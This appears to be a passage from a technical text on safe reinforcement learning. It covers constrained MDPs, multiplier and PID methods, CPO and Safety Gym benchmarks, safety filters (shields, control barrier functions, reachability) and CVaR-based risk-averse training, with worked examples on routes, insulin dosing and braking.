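The best policy often randomises. Kushwaha and colleagues mention this for problems with several constraints, but the example of the two routes shows that one constraint is enough. In the earlier insulin example, the doctor allowed an average of 15 minutes of low glucose a day and wanted the middle of the three settings. The best policy within that limit would instead pick a setting at random each morning, aggressive with probability three quarters and cautious otherwise. It would average 18.5 hours a day in range, compared with 16 for the middle setting, and exactly 15 minutes of low glucose. But every aggressive day would bring 20 minutes of low glucose, and a doctor who objects to this wants a limit on each day rather than on the average.

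The budget also permits some crashes. With a limit of an average of 0.02 crashes per trip, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a year can expect 200 crashes and stay within budget.

### Adjusting the multiplier during training

A learning program does not know the crash probabilities in advance, so it adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn. It improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, estimates the cost of the result, and then updates the multiplier:

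$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The multiplier rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose the program finds the best route for the current multiplier $\lambda$ in each round, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 900. Starting with a multiplier of zero, the program takes the fast route, exceeds the limit by 0.03 and raises $\lambda$ by 27. After four such rounds $\lambda$ is 108, and the program switches to the slow route. The crash probability is then 0.01 below the limit, so $\lambda$ drops by 9 to 99 and the program returns to the fast route. From then on it repeats a cycle of one fast round and three slow ones. The cycle as a whole gives the optimal mixture of the two routes, but no single round uses the optimal policy, and the crash probability in the fast rounds is two and a half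 times the limit. A smaller learning rate reduces the swings in $\lambda$ but prolongs the dangerous start. With an $\alpha$ of 90, the program takes the fast route for 38 rounds before it first switches.

Real programs change their policies more gradually, but they oscillate for a similar reason. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) explain in *SGPC* that the multiplier falls once the policy meets the limit, which lets the reward dominate until the policy breaks the limit again. They suggest that inaccurate reward estimates contribute, because the program has trained mostly on behaviour outside or near the edge of the safe region. The multiplier can also adjust too slowly when the program's skill suddenly improves. In the circle task of Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with a multiplier roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and its costs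 jumped. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, approached this as a problem in control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and it tends to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues added a term proportional to the present violation and another that depends on how fast the cost is changing. The general form of such a controller, known as PID, is

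$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{i \le k} e_i + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big)$$

where $e_k$ is the cost minus the limit in round $k$, and the three $K$ values set the strength of each term. Suppose a patient's average time with low glucose rises from 5 minutes to 8 and then 11, under a limit of 15. The ordinary multiplier continues to fall, because the cost is still below the limit. The last term of the PID formula pushes the multiplier up before the violation happens.

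Stooke and colleagues reported the best results so far on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers on its tasks, even after considerable tuning.

Like a fixed penalty, either kind of multiplier can fail when a small sample happens to contain no harm. The definition of a constrained MDP includes no equivalent of Thomas's failure probability δ, so it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

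### Constrained Policy Optimization

Multiplier methods aim to meet the limit by the end of training. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to meet it too. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), must therefore predict the cost of a new policy $\pi'$ from data collected under the current policy $\pi$. It relies on an upper bound on how much the cost can change:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \text{ from } \pi,\; a \text{ from } \pi'}\left[A_C(s,a) + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(s)\right]$$

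The term $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with what the current policy would incur on average from there. Averaging it over the states that the current policy visits gives a prediction of the change in cost. But the new policy will visit somewhat different states, and the second term allows for the resulting error. $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. If the vehicle changes its chance of taking the fast route from 0.25 to 0.35, $D_{TV}$ is 0.1. The constant $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average extra cost that the new policy would incur.

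With exact averages and a safe starting policy, an algorithm could meet the limit throughout training by keeping this upper bound within the budget at every update. Achiam and colleagues found this impractical, because when $\gamma$ is close to 1 the error term becomes so large that the policy can only take tiny steps. CPO therefore leaves the error term out of its constraint. Instead, it keeps each new policy inside a *trust region*, which means that the average KL divergence from the old policy, another measure of difference between action probabilities, is at most a small number $\kappa$. The remaining guarantee is weaker:

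$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\kappa = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.1, the last term is 140. If no step has a cost above 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the formula excludes no possible total in this case.

The working version of CPO adds further approximations. It estimates the averages from a sample of episodes and replaces the cost and the KL divergence with simpler formulas that are accurate only for small steps. A final check shortens any step whose estimated cost is above the limit. If errors still push the policy so far over the limit that no permitted step can bring it back, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by raising the cost of states from which a learned model predicted trouble soon. *Projection-Based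 Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids updates that have no solution by first improving the reward and then moving the policy to a nearby one that satisfies the constraint.

In the 2017 experiments, CPO held the cost close to the limit on simulated robots with up to 102 state variables. A multiplier method with the same kind of trust region often overshot or overcorrected during training, although it usually met the limit in the end.

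### What Safety Gym found

A larger comparison two years later reversed this result, using a common set of tasks that OpenAI built for it. OpenAI announced the release of the tasks in *Safety Gym* (November 2019) and said they were meant to measure progress towards programs that respect safety constraints while they train.

Ray and colleagues used three simulated robots: a simple one that turns and drives, a wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangers such as hazard zones, fragile vases and moving objects. Combining the three robots and three activities with two levels of clutter gave 18 tasks, and the layout changed at random in every episode. The limit was an average of 25 steps with unsafe contact per 1,000-step episode.

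The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, scores 1. TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region algorithm that CPO extends.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
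| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods came close to meeting the limit but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but exceeded the limit on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors and infer that these tasks were harder than those in the 2017 paper. They left out the learned safety margin from that paper, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to CPO. They ran each algorithm only three times per task and tuned the settings by hand.

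Neither multiplier method learned to walk safely on the Doggo tasks, where their returns were 0.00 and 0.05 on the same scale. PPO and TRPO learned to control the robot well when they ignored costs. A robot that makes no progress can meet a cost limit without learning anything useful about safety. Ray and colleagues also point out that a program with no model of its surroundings and no store of past episodes has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

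### How often current methods meet the limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor to these tasks. Liu and colleagues used eight of the new tasks, five in which a robot must move without exceeding a speed limit and three in which it must navigate among hazards. They trained every algorithm five times on each task and tested the resulting policies over 500 episodes. They repeated four of the tasks with a stricter cost limit of 5. The table shows the number of tasks on which the average cost in testing was within the limit. Where it gives two numbers, they are for versions built on SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms that reuse old episodes.

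| Method | Limit of 25 (8 tasks) | Limit of 5 (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2 | not tested |
| Ordinary multiplier | 4 and 5 | 1 and 1 |
| PID multiplier | 5 and 6 | 1 and 1 |
| CVPO | 7 | 3 |
| SGPC | 8 and 8 | 4 and 4 |

CVPO includes the constraint by solving a small optimisation problem at each update. Liu and colleagues' SGPC tries small random changes to each action during training. If a changed action has a lower predicted cost, SGPC pulls the policy towards it. The weight on this pull doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe, which is meant to prevent the usual oscillation.

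Multiplier methods, the most common approach, missed the looser limit on about three in eight tasks and the stricter limit on three in four. Some missed by a lot, including one ordinary multiplier method that averaged a cost of 390 on a hopping robot when the limit was 5. SGPC's perfect score needs independent confirmation because its developers ran the comparison. CPO's poor score is partly due to short training. It learns only from fresh episodes, and Liu and colleagues trained it for 1 to 3 million steps per task, compared with at least 10 million in Safety Gym.

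Single episodes could exceed the limit even when the average was within it. When a point robot trained with the SAC version of SGPC had to reach a series of goals, its average cost was 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7. Because costs can't be negative, a standard deviation that large means some episodes exceeded the limit of 25.

### From an average to a stricter limit

The main objection to an expected-cost limit is that a policy can meet it and still have some episodes with very high costs. *Saute RL* reports that when TRPO with a multiplier drove a simulated car to a goal, the average cost was about 17, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 64. Defenders of constrained MDPs reply that a user who cares about bad episodes should choose a different constraint. Ray and colleagues list several that fit the same framework, including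 limits on the probability of a high total cost and on the average cost of the worst outcomes.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how such constraints relate to one another. They compared seven forms. An expected-cost limit applies to the average total, while a *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that anything unsafe happens at any point in an episode. The second is hard to optimise directly, but an inequality connects the two:

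$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; \sum_{h} \Pr(\text{step } h \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

The first part holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The equality holds because each unsafe step adds exactly 1 to the count. A limit of 0.02 on the expected number of unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 2 per cent of episodes contain an unsafe step. Limits on the chance of harm at each step can be added up in the same way. If a glucose sensor takes 288 readings a day and the chance of a dangerous low at each one is at most 0.0001, the chance of at least one that day is at most 0.0288.

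This approach can be too strict. A policy with 20 unsafe steps in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the rest, has an expected count of 0.2 but a violation probability of only 0.01. The inequality is also useless for a budget like Safety Gym's, because an expected count of 25 allows a violation in every episode. The count must also be undiscounted, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the total, so a policy could satisfy a discounted budget by postponing its crashes.

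A stricter option is an *almost-sure* constraint, under which the total cost must stay within the budget with probability 1 instead of on average. Wachi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a limit at every step. Without discounting, the remaining budget starts at $d$ and shrinks by the cost of each step:

$$b_0 = d, \qquad b_{h+1} = b_h - c_h$$

Since costs are never negative, the total stays within $d$ exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. *Saute RL* therefore adds the remaining budget to the state. An insulin calculator that allows 15 minutes of low glucose a day could then dose more cautiously once a patient has had 12 minutes.

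In the simulated car, this reduced the average cost from about 17 to 0.22, and at least 99 per cent of episodes had no cost. The average task score was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for TRPO with a multiplier, a small difference given the variation between episodes. But the remaining episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22 to produce the overall average of 0.22. These figures come from policies still in training, and they show that an algorithm designed for an almost-sure constraint may not always meet a strict one.

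Stricter constraints usually lower the return, as Wachi and colleagues note, and some cannot be met by any policy. Even the slow route has a 0.01 chance of a crash, so no mixture of the two routes can guarantee no crashes. An operator who wants that guarantee needs another option, such as a way to stop safely before a crash becomes unavoidable.

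## Safe as never entering a state from which harm cannot be avoided

An average is the wrong measure for some failures. A drone that hits the ground may be wrecked, and careful driving on later trips doesn't make up for hitting a pedestrian. Control engineers and specialists in formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets its specification) therefore aim to prevent every such failure. They put a *safety filter* between the learning program and the machine. The filter checks every proposed action against a model of the machine and its surroundings, and replaces any action that could make harm unavoidable.

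The main attraction is that any learning program can be used. A large neural network is hard to analyse, but a rule such as "always be able to stop before the obstacle" may be simple enough to enforce with certainty. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues make this argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), and add that the protection doesn't depend on how fast the program learns. It works from the start of training, when the policy is at its worst. However, someone has to supply the model, which the multiplier methods for constrained MDPs do not need.

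### Harmless now, and still recoverable

A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead has not yet hit anything. If its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second, it soon will. A car at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so with a gap $d$ its state is recoverable only if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. This calculation ignores steering and assumes that the brakes act at once. The *recoverable set* contains all the states from which some sequence of actions can still avoid harm.

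A filter uses this set by predicting one step ahead. Suppose the gap is 50 metres and the filter checks an action every half-second. Holding the speed at 20 m/s would reduce the gap to 40 metres, which is just enough to stop, so the filter allows it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave the car at 21 m/s with a gap of just under 40 metres, but it would need 44 metres to stop, so the filter blocks it. If the car holds its speed, full braking is the only action the filter will allow at the next check.

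The filter provably keeps the car safe. The car starts in a recoverable state, and every permitted action leads to another recoverable state, so the car never reaches a harmful state. A permitted action always exists, because a state with no safe way forward would not count as recoverable. The filter enforces what Wachi and colleagues call an almost-sure constraint.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the best actions available, which a particular policy may not take. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states from which a given policy will keep satisfying them. For example, a policy that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If an obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the car could still stop in time by braking harder, but this policy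 would crash it. The filter must therefore be able to override the policy while the car can still stop in time.

The proof also depends on the car being able to brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A filter that still uses 5 m/s² will approve that speed with a gap of 42 metres. Even if the car brakes fully from that moment, it hits the lorry at 8 m/s.

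Filters differ in how they represent the recoverable set and in how much model error they can tolerate. The three most common methods in the literature are shields, control barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

### Shields built from a written rule

A *shield*, in the strict sense, is a filter that a program builds from a written safety rule. Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a 100-litre hot water tank. An open inlet valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Within these rules, the learning program tries to save energy without being told how energy use depends on the water level.

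The designer writes the rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The limits on the water level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). One of the two clauses about the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

This means that whenever the valve goes from open to closed, it stays closed for two more steps.

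A program translates the rule into an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them. The states record facts such as how long ago the valve moved. The designer supplies a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which describes how the water level can change. The abstraction may be coarse, but it must allow for every change in level that could happen in the real tank.

The program then combines the two automata into a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and the environment, which determines the water level. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The program starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes any in which every valve setting might lead to a state outside the set. It repeats this until no more states can be removed. The remaining states are the recoverable set, and the shield permits an action only if every outcome the abstraction allows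 stays inside it.

Opening the tank's valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, when users may draw 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. An engineer could work out these two limits by hand, but this would be harder for a rule with dozens of interacting clauses.

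If the abstraction covers everything the tank does, the rule holds throughout training and use. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

In one shielding experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. The shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away, and the program built the shield in two seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing when the experiment ended, while the shielded car never crashed and its rewards rose faster. In the water tank experiment, learners with and without a shield both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the shield prevented violations and left the score unchanged. The car's result was perhaps to be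 expected, because a crash reduced the learner's reward as well as breaking the rule. A shield that blocks a high-reward action could reduce the learner's reward.

The size of the game limits this method. The game needs a state for every combination of rule state and abstraction state, so each added variable multiplies the number of states. Two such tanks with a shared rule could need 602² states, or about 360,000. Designers can reduce the number by leaving out variables that don't affect safety, as Alshiekh and colleagues did when they gave the car's shield information about nearby walls instead of the car's exact position and heading.

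A shield computed in advance also enforces a fixed rule, and researchers are working to relax this restriction. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with rules that contain adjustable parameters. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about repairing a shield's specification while preserving liveness, the requirement that something useful eventually happens. Without it, a shield could let a car stay parked forever.

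### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

Shields suit problems with a few distinct actions, such as opening or closing a valve. For a machine whose steering or motor force varies continuously, engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. For the braking car, a natural choice is the spare distance, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. The filter requires every action to satisfy

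$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

where the designer chooses $\eta$ between 0 and 1. It is the largest fraction of the safety margin that the system may use up in one step. If $h$ is not negative now, the condition prevents it from becoming negative at the next step. A small $\eta$ makes the car ease off early, while $\eta = 1$ lets it go straight to the edge of the safe set.

When the learner's action $a^{RL}$ breaks this condition, the filter adds the smallest correction $u$ that restores it:

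$$\min_u \|u\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(s_{t+1}\text{ after } a^{RL}+u\big) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

The corrected action must also stay within what the motors or brakes can deliver. Suppose the car is again at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 metres, so $h$ is 10 metres. The filter acts every tenth of a second and $\eta$ is 0.2, so $h$ must be at least 8 metres at the next step. The learner proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², which would reduce $h$ to about 7.6. Holding the speed would reduce it to exactly 8, so the filter only cancels the acceleration. One step later the minimum is 6.4, and the filter brakes at about 1 m/s². It brakes harder at each step after that, so the car slows smoothly instead of making an emergency stop.

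Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined this filter with reinforcement learning. They used barrier functions that are linear in the state and a model in which the action has a linear effect, so the correction is the solution of a small quadratic program, a standard optimization problem that a computer can solve at every time step. The number of unknowns depends on the number of motors, so the computation grows slowly as the state gains variables.

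The method needs a rough model of the machine and a valid $h$. To allow for errors in the model, Cheng and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function from data and how uncertain that estimate is. The filter adds a margin that grows with the uncertainty, about two standard deviations for 95 per cent confidence. They prove that the system stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$, provided a valid correction exists in every safe state. If the brakes are too weak for any correction to work, the filter picks the action that violates the condition least.

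Cheng and colleagues' main test was a simulated line of five cars in congested traffic. The program controlled the fourth car and tried to save fuel, while the filter enforced a gap of 2 metres. The filter's model left out drag and predicted the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. They trained two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, with and without the filter. There were no violations during training with the filter, while almost every trial without it included collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster with the filter and usually reached a higher return, although in some runs plain TRPO did about as well. DDPG never found a good policy with or without the filter, but the filtered version still kept the 2-metre gap.

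### Reachability against the worst disturbance

Cheng and colleagues assume that a valid safe set is already known, and acknowledge that computing one is difficult. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one from the equations of motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the method as a game between the controller and a disturbance, such as the wind or another aircraft, that can respond to the controller's choice at every instant. Wind doesn't respond this way, but the guarantee has to cover the worst possible wind for the chosen action.

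In a simplified version with separate time steps, let $l(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the nearest harmful state, with a negative value if $s$ is itself harmful. The calculation starts with $V_0 = l$ and repeats

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min\Big(l(s),\; \max_{a}\,\min_{b}\, V_k(s')\Big)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ and disturbance $b$. The inner minimum selects the worst disturbance and the outer maximum selects the best action against it. The term $l(s)$ ensures that a state that is already harmful never counts as safe. When the values stop changing, $V(s)$ is the closest the system will come to harm under the best control and the worst disturbance. Bansal and colleagues work in continuous time, where the repeated update becomes a partial differential equation.

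States with $V(s) \ge 0$ are recoverable. The calculation also gives the best evasive action for each state, so the filter can leave the learner's actions unchanged while $V$ is positive and take over at the boundary. In the braking example, if the disturbance can cancel up to 1 m/s² of braking, a state at 20 m/s is recoverable only if at least 50 metres remain. A filter built on this recoverable set would have blocked the fatal approach at 42 metres.

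The user needs equations of motion, a full measurement of the state and a bound on the disturbance. The guarantee then covers every disturbance within the bound, however unlikely. Robust MDPs apply similar worst-case reasoning to the return.

The drawback is that the standard method needs a lot of computation, because it stores $V$ on a grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, three need a million and six need a trillion. Bansal and colleagues report exact results for quadrotor models with six and ten variables, but only because the equations split into smaller linked systems. Updating the set while a machine operates is even harder. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), Herbert, Choi and colleagues say that earlier methods could make such updates for only about two variables. They made updates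 at least ten times faster by splitting the system, starting from the previous solution and adapting the grid. They demonstrated this on a simulated ten-variable quadcopter in wind.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested a reachability filter on a real quadrotor that was learning to fly. They reduced the problem to two variables, height and vertical speed, and left sideways movement to an ordinary onboard controller. The filter had to keep the vehicle between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres, despite unmodelled accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s².

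The learning program began in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor dropped. As it neared the floor, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped the fall. The filter kept intervening for some time, but after about 40 seconds the learned controller could climb, and after 60 it roughly followed its target path, which came within 10 centimetres of the floor. The quadrotor never crashed. Fisac and colleagues report no comparison flight without the filter and plot height instead of return, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the filter reduced performance. They do say that it slowed learning at first, because while the filter was in control, the program got data on the results of the filter's commands instead of its own.

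### When the model is wrong

All of these proofs are about a model, and critics object that no model of a street or a patient is accurate. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable, because without one we cannot tell which actions are dangerous. The user can, however, choose a cautious model. If a filter assumes 4 m/s² of braking on every road, its guarantee will hold on both wet and dry roads, but it will keep the car 10 metres further back than necessary when the road is dry.

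However, Fisac and colleagues point out that a larger bound on the error produces a smaller safe set, which may be empty. If a filter for motorway driving had to allow for the possibility that any neighbouring car might swerve in front at any moment, no state would be recoverable at normal speeds. Engineers therefore have to exclude some possibilities, and the guarantee does not cover them.

The filter can also test its model while it runs. Fisac and colleagues flew a lighter quadrotor with an error bound of 2 m/s², then switched on a fan that the model didn't include. With the original filter, the vehicle hit the ground repeatedly. In another flight, a program compared the measured disturbance with the bound, and the filter took control whenever the probability that the bound still held became too low. The vehicle then stayed out of the disturbed air and did not crash. In a separate test,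 the quadrotor recomputed its safe set from ten seconds of flight data and got one that was too large, but the same check kept it away from the ground until more data had corrected the error. These results are good evidence that a filter should monitor its assumptions, although they come from single flights and the fast version of the check that they used gives only a local guarantee.

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues offers no protection once the environment departs from its abstraction. Its construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to be correct in environments that match the abstraction. If a pipe burst and the tank lost 3 litres a second, the shield would permit every action from then on. An engineer could use the mismatch to trigger a switch to manual control, but would have to add that mechanism separately.

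Even with an accurate model, the filter can fail if it has the wrong state. Fisac and colleagues measured the quadrotor's position with a motion-capture system in a laboratory, and in *Seaquest* the shield took its inputs directly from the game simulator. A car on a public road has to estimate the gap from cameras or radar. If the true gap is 38 metres and the sensor reports 42, the filter may brake too late, as it would if the brakes were weaker than the model assumed.

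### Learned boundaries and the missing proof

For machines with many variables or no reliable equations, researchers often train a neural network to represent the barrier function. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys this work, and *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) extends it to control without a model. The safety proof requires the barrier condition to hold in every state of the set, but training tests it only on a sample. If the network is wrong in even one region, the system can leave the set.

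Hao and colleagues provide a recent example of how well a learned boundary can do. They train a network to estimate how much future harm a policy will cause from each state. In the simplest case, with a fixed policy and no randomness, the quantity is

$$F(s) = \gamma^{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the policy first breaks a constraint, and $F$ is zero if it never does. The states with $F(s) = 0$ are exactly those from which the policy stays safe.

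Hao and colleagues tested the method on an emergency-braking problem with a known solution. The learned boundary followed the true one over most of the state space. The trained policy broke no constraint from any of the starting states they evaluated, and its performance was on average 1.05 per cent short of the optimum. These results are strong, but a proof would require the boundary to be correct over the whole state space. Errors can go unnoticed where harm is many steps away, because discounting shrinks its value, as it does in a discounted cost budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 1,000 steps away gives a value of 0.00004, far below the usual error of a neural network. In practice, they treat any value below a small threshold as safe. They use the estimate to guide the policy's updates, and have no filter that blocks individual actions.

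Verifying the network after training can restore the proof. One way is to divide the safe set into small boxes and compute the worst value that the barrier condition can take in each. As with grids, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bansal and colleagues mention that some neural approximations have conservative guarantees, but the results they cite are for systems with two or three variables. An unverified learned filter may still prevent many accidents, but its developers need to measure its failure rate by testing, as they would for any other learned component, and cannot claim that harm is impossible.

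### When the learner depends on the filter

A shield also affects what the learner learns. Suppose the learner proposes full throttle towards a wall and the shield brakes instead. The designer has to decide which action gets credit for the result. If the proposed action gets the reward, full throttle looks like a good choice and can become part of the final policy. If the proposed action is punished instead, the learner tends to avoid it, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the policy may still contain unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

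*Guardian* deliberately separates a learner, which explores without restrictions, from a guardian, which carries out the permitted action closest to the one the learner proposes. The program records the action carried out, so its data match what the machine did, and it considers only permitted actions when it estimates future reward. The learner's own policy can still favour forbidden actions, so this system also needs its guardian permanently.

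Cheng and colleagues tried to teach the learner the filter's corrections. They trained a second network to imitate past corrections and added its output to the learner's proposals, so that each update started from the action the machine had taken. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright, using a model that overstated its mass and length by 40 per cent. Under the first policy, the pendulum swung to the edge of the safe range and the filter held it there. By the last round of training, the filter made no corrections in the trials they show. *CBF-RL* (2025) also applies barrier-function filtering during training. A filter that makes no corrections in familiar conditions may still be needed in unfamiliar ones, and Cheng and colleagues' guarantee applies only while the filter is running.

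Many engineers would accept this dependence and keep the filter permanently, as designers of some flight systems do with backup controllers. The filter's reliability then becomes critical, because a software fault could leave the car with a policy that never learned to brake. Developers can find out how serious such a fault would be by switching the filter off in a simulator and counting how often the trained policy crashes.

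## Safe as protection against rare losses and wrong models

A safety filter can guarantee that no harm occurs only if the machine always has a safe option, and in many problems, such as the choice between the two delivery routes, it has none. Limiting the average harm instead still allows rare disasters. Suppose policy A costs 1 in every episode, while policy B costs nothing in 99 per cent of episodes and 100 in the rest. Both cost 1 on average, so a limit on expected cost treats them as equal, although a loss of 100 might bankrupt the operator.

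García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which the average is even more misleading. If we ignore a small term common to both policies, one has an average return of 311 and the other 310. In the worst case, the first returns 44 and the second still returns 310. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first policy because its average is higher by one, even though its worst case is lower by 266.

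Risk-averse methods treat the model's probabilities as correct but give more weight to bad outcomes, while robust methods allow for the probabilities being wrong. For example, if policy B's disasters happen in 3 per cent of episodes instead of the predicted 1 per cent, its average cost is 3.

### Measuring the worst episodes

Risk-averse methods often use two measures from finance, which Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define for the return $R$ of an episode:

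$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{z : \Pr(R \le z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_x(R)\,dx$$

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the highest return among the worst fraction α of episodes. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean return over those episodes. If a cost of 100 is treated as a return of −100, the CVaR for the worst 1 per cent is −1 for policy A and −100 for policy B.

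For the worst 5 per cent of episodes, value at risk is −1 for A and 0 for B, so B ranks higher. Value at risk measures where the bad episodes begin, not how bad they get. CVaR averages over the worst 5 per cent. Disasters make up a fifth of those episodes for B, so its CVaR is −20. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

### Training on the worst episodes

The standard training method comes from *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014), which used it to learn a risk-sensitive way of playing Tetris. The program runs its policy for $N$ episodes, estimates the value at risk, and discards every episode above it. It then changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ in the direction

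$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \text{VaR}_\alpha} (R_i - \text{VaR}_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

The inner sum is the direction that would make the actions in episode $i$ more likely. The bracket is negative for any episode below the threshold, so the update makes that episode's actions less likely, and the effect is stronger for worse episodes.

Training on the worst episodes takes far more data than training on the average. With α = 0.05, the program discards 95 per cent of its episodes. If disasters happen in 1 per cent of episodes, a batch of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and a batch needs about 300 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. To average over 100 episodes from the worst 1 per cent, the program has to run 10,000.

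The update can also vanish. In policy B's worst 1 per cent of cases, every return equals the value at risk, −100, so the bracket is zero and the program learns nothing from these losses. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) says researchers often overlook this problem because they assume rewards vary continuously. It also points out limits in earlier remedies. One collects extra data from high-risk situations, which requires some control over chance events. This is possible in a simulator, but not in a hospital, which cannot choose when its patients fall ill. Another mixes the risk-averse policy with an ordinary one, and works mainly where the two would usually choose the same action.

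Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its return $R$ at a ceiling $C$, then maximise the average of $\min(R, C)$. With a ceiling of −1, policy A averages −1 and policy B averages 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−100) = −1.99, so the method selects A. They prove that if the ceiling equals the value at risk of the best CVaR policy, this method has the same solution as maximising CVaR directly. That value is not known in advance, so the method estimates it from recent batches.

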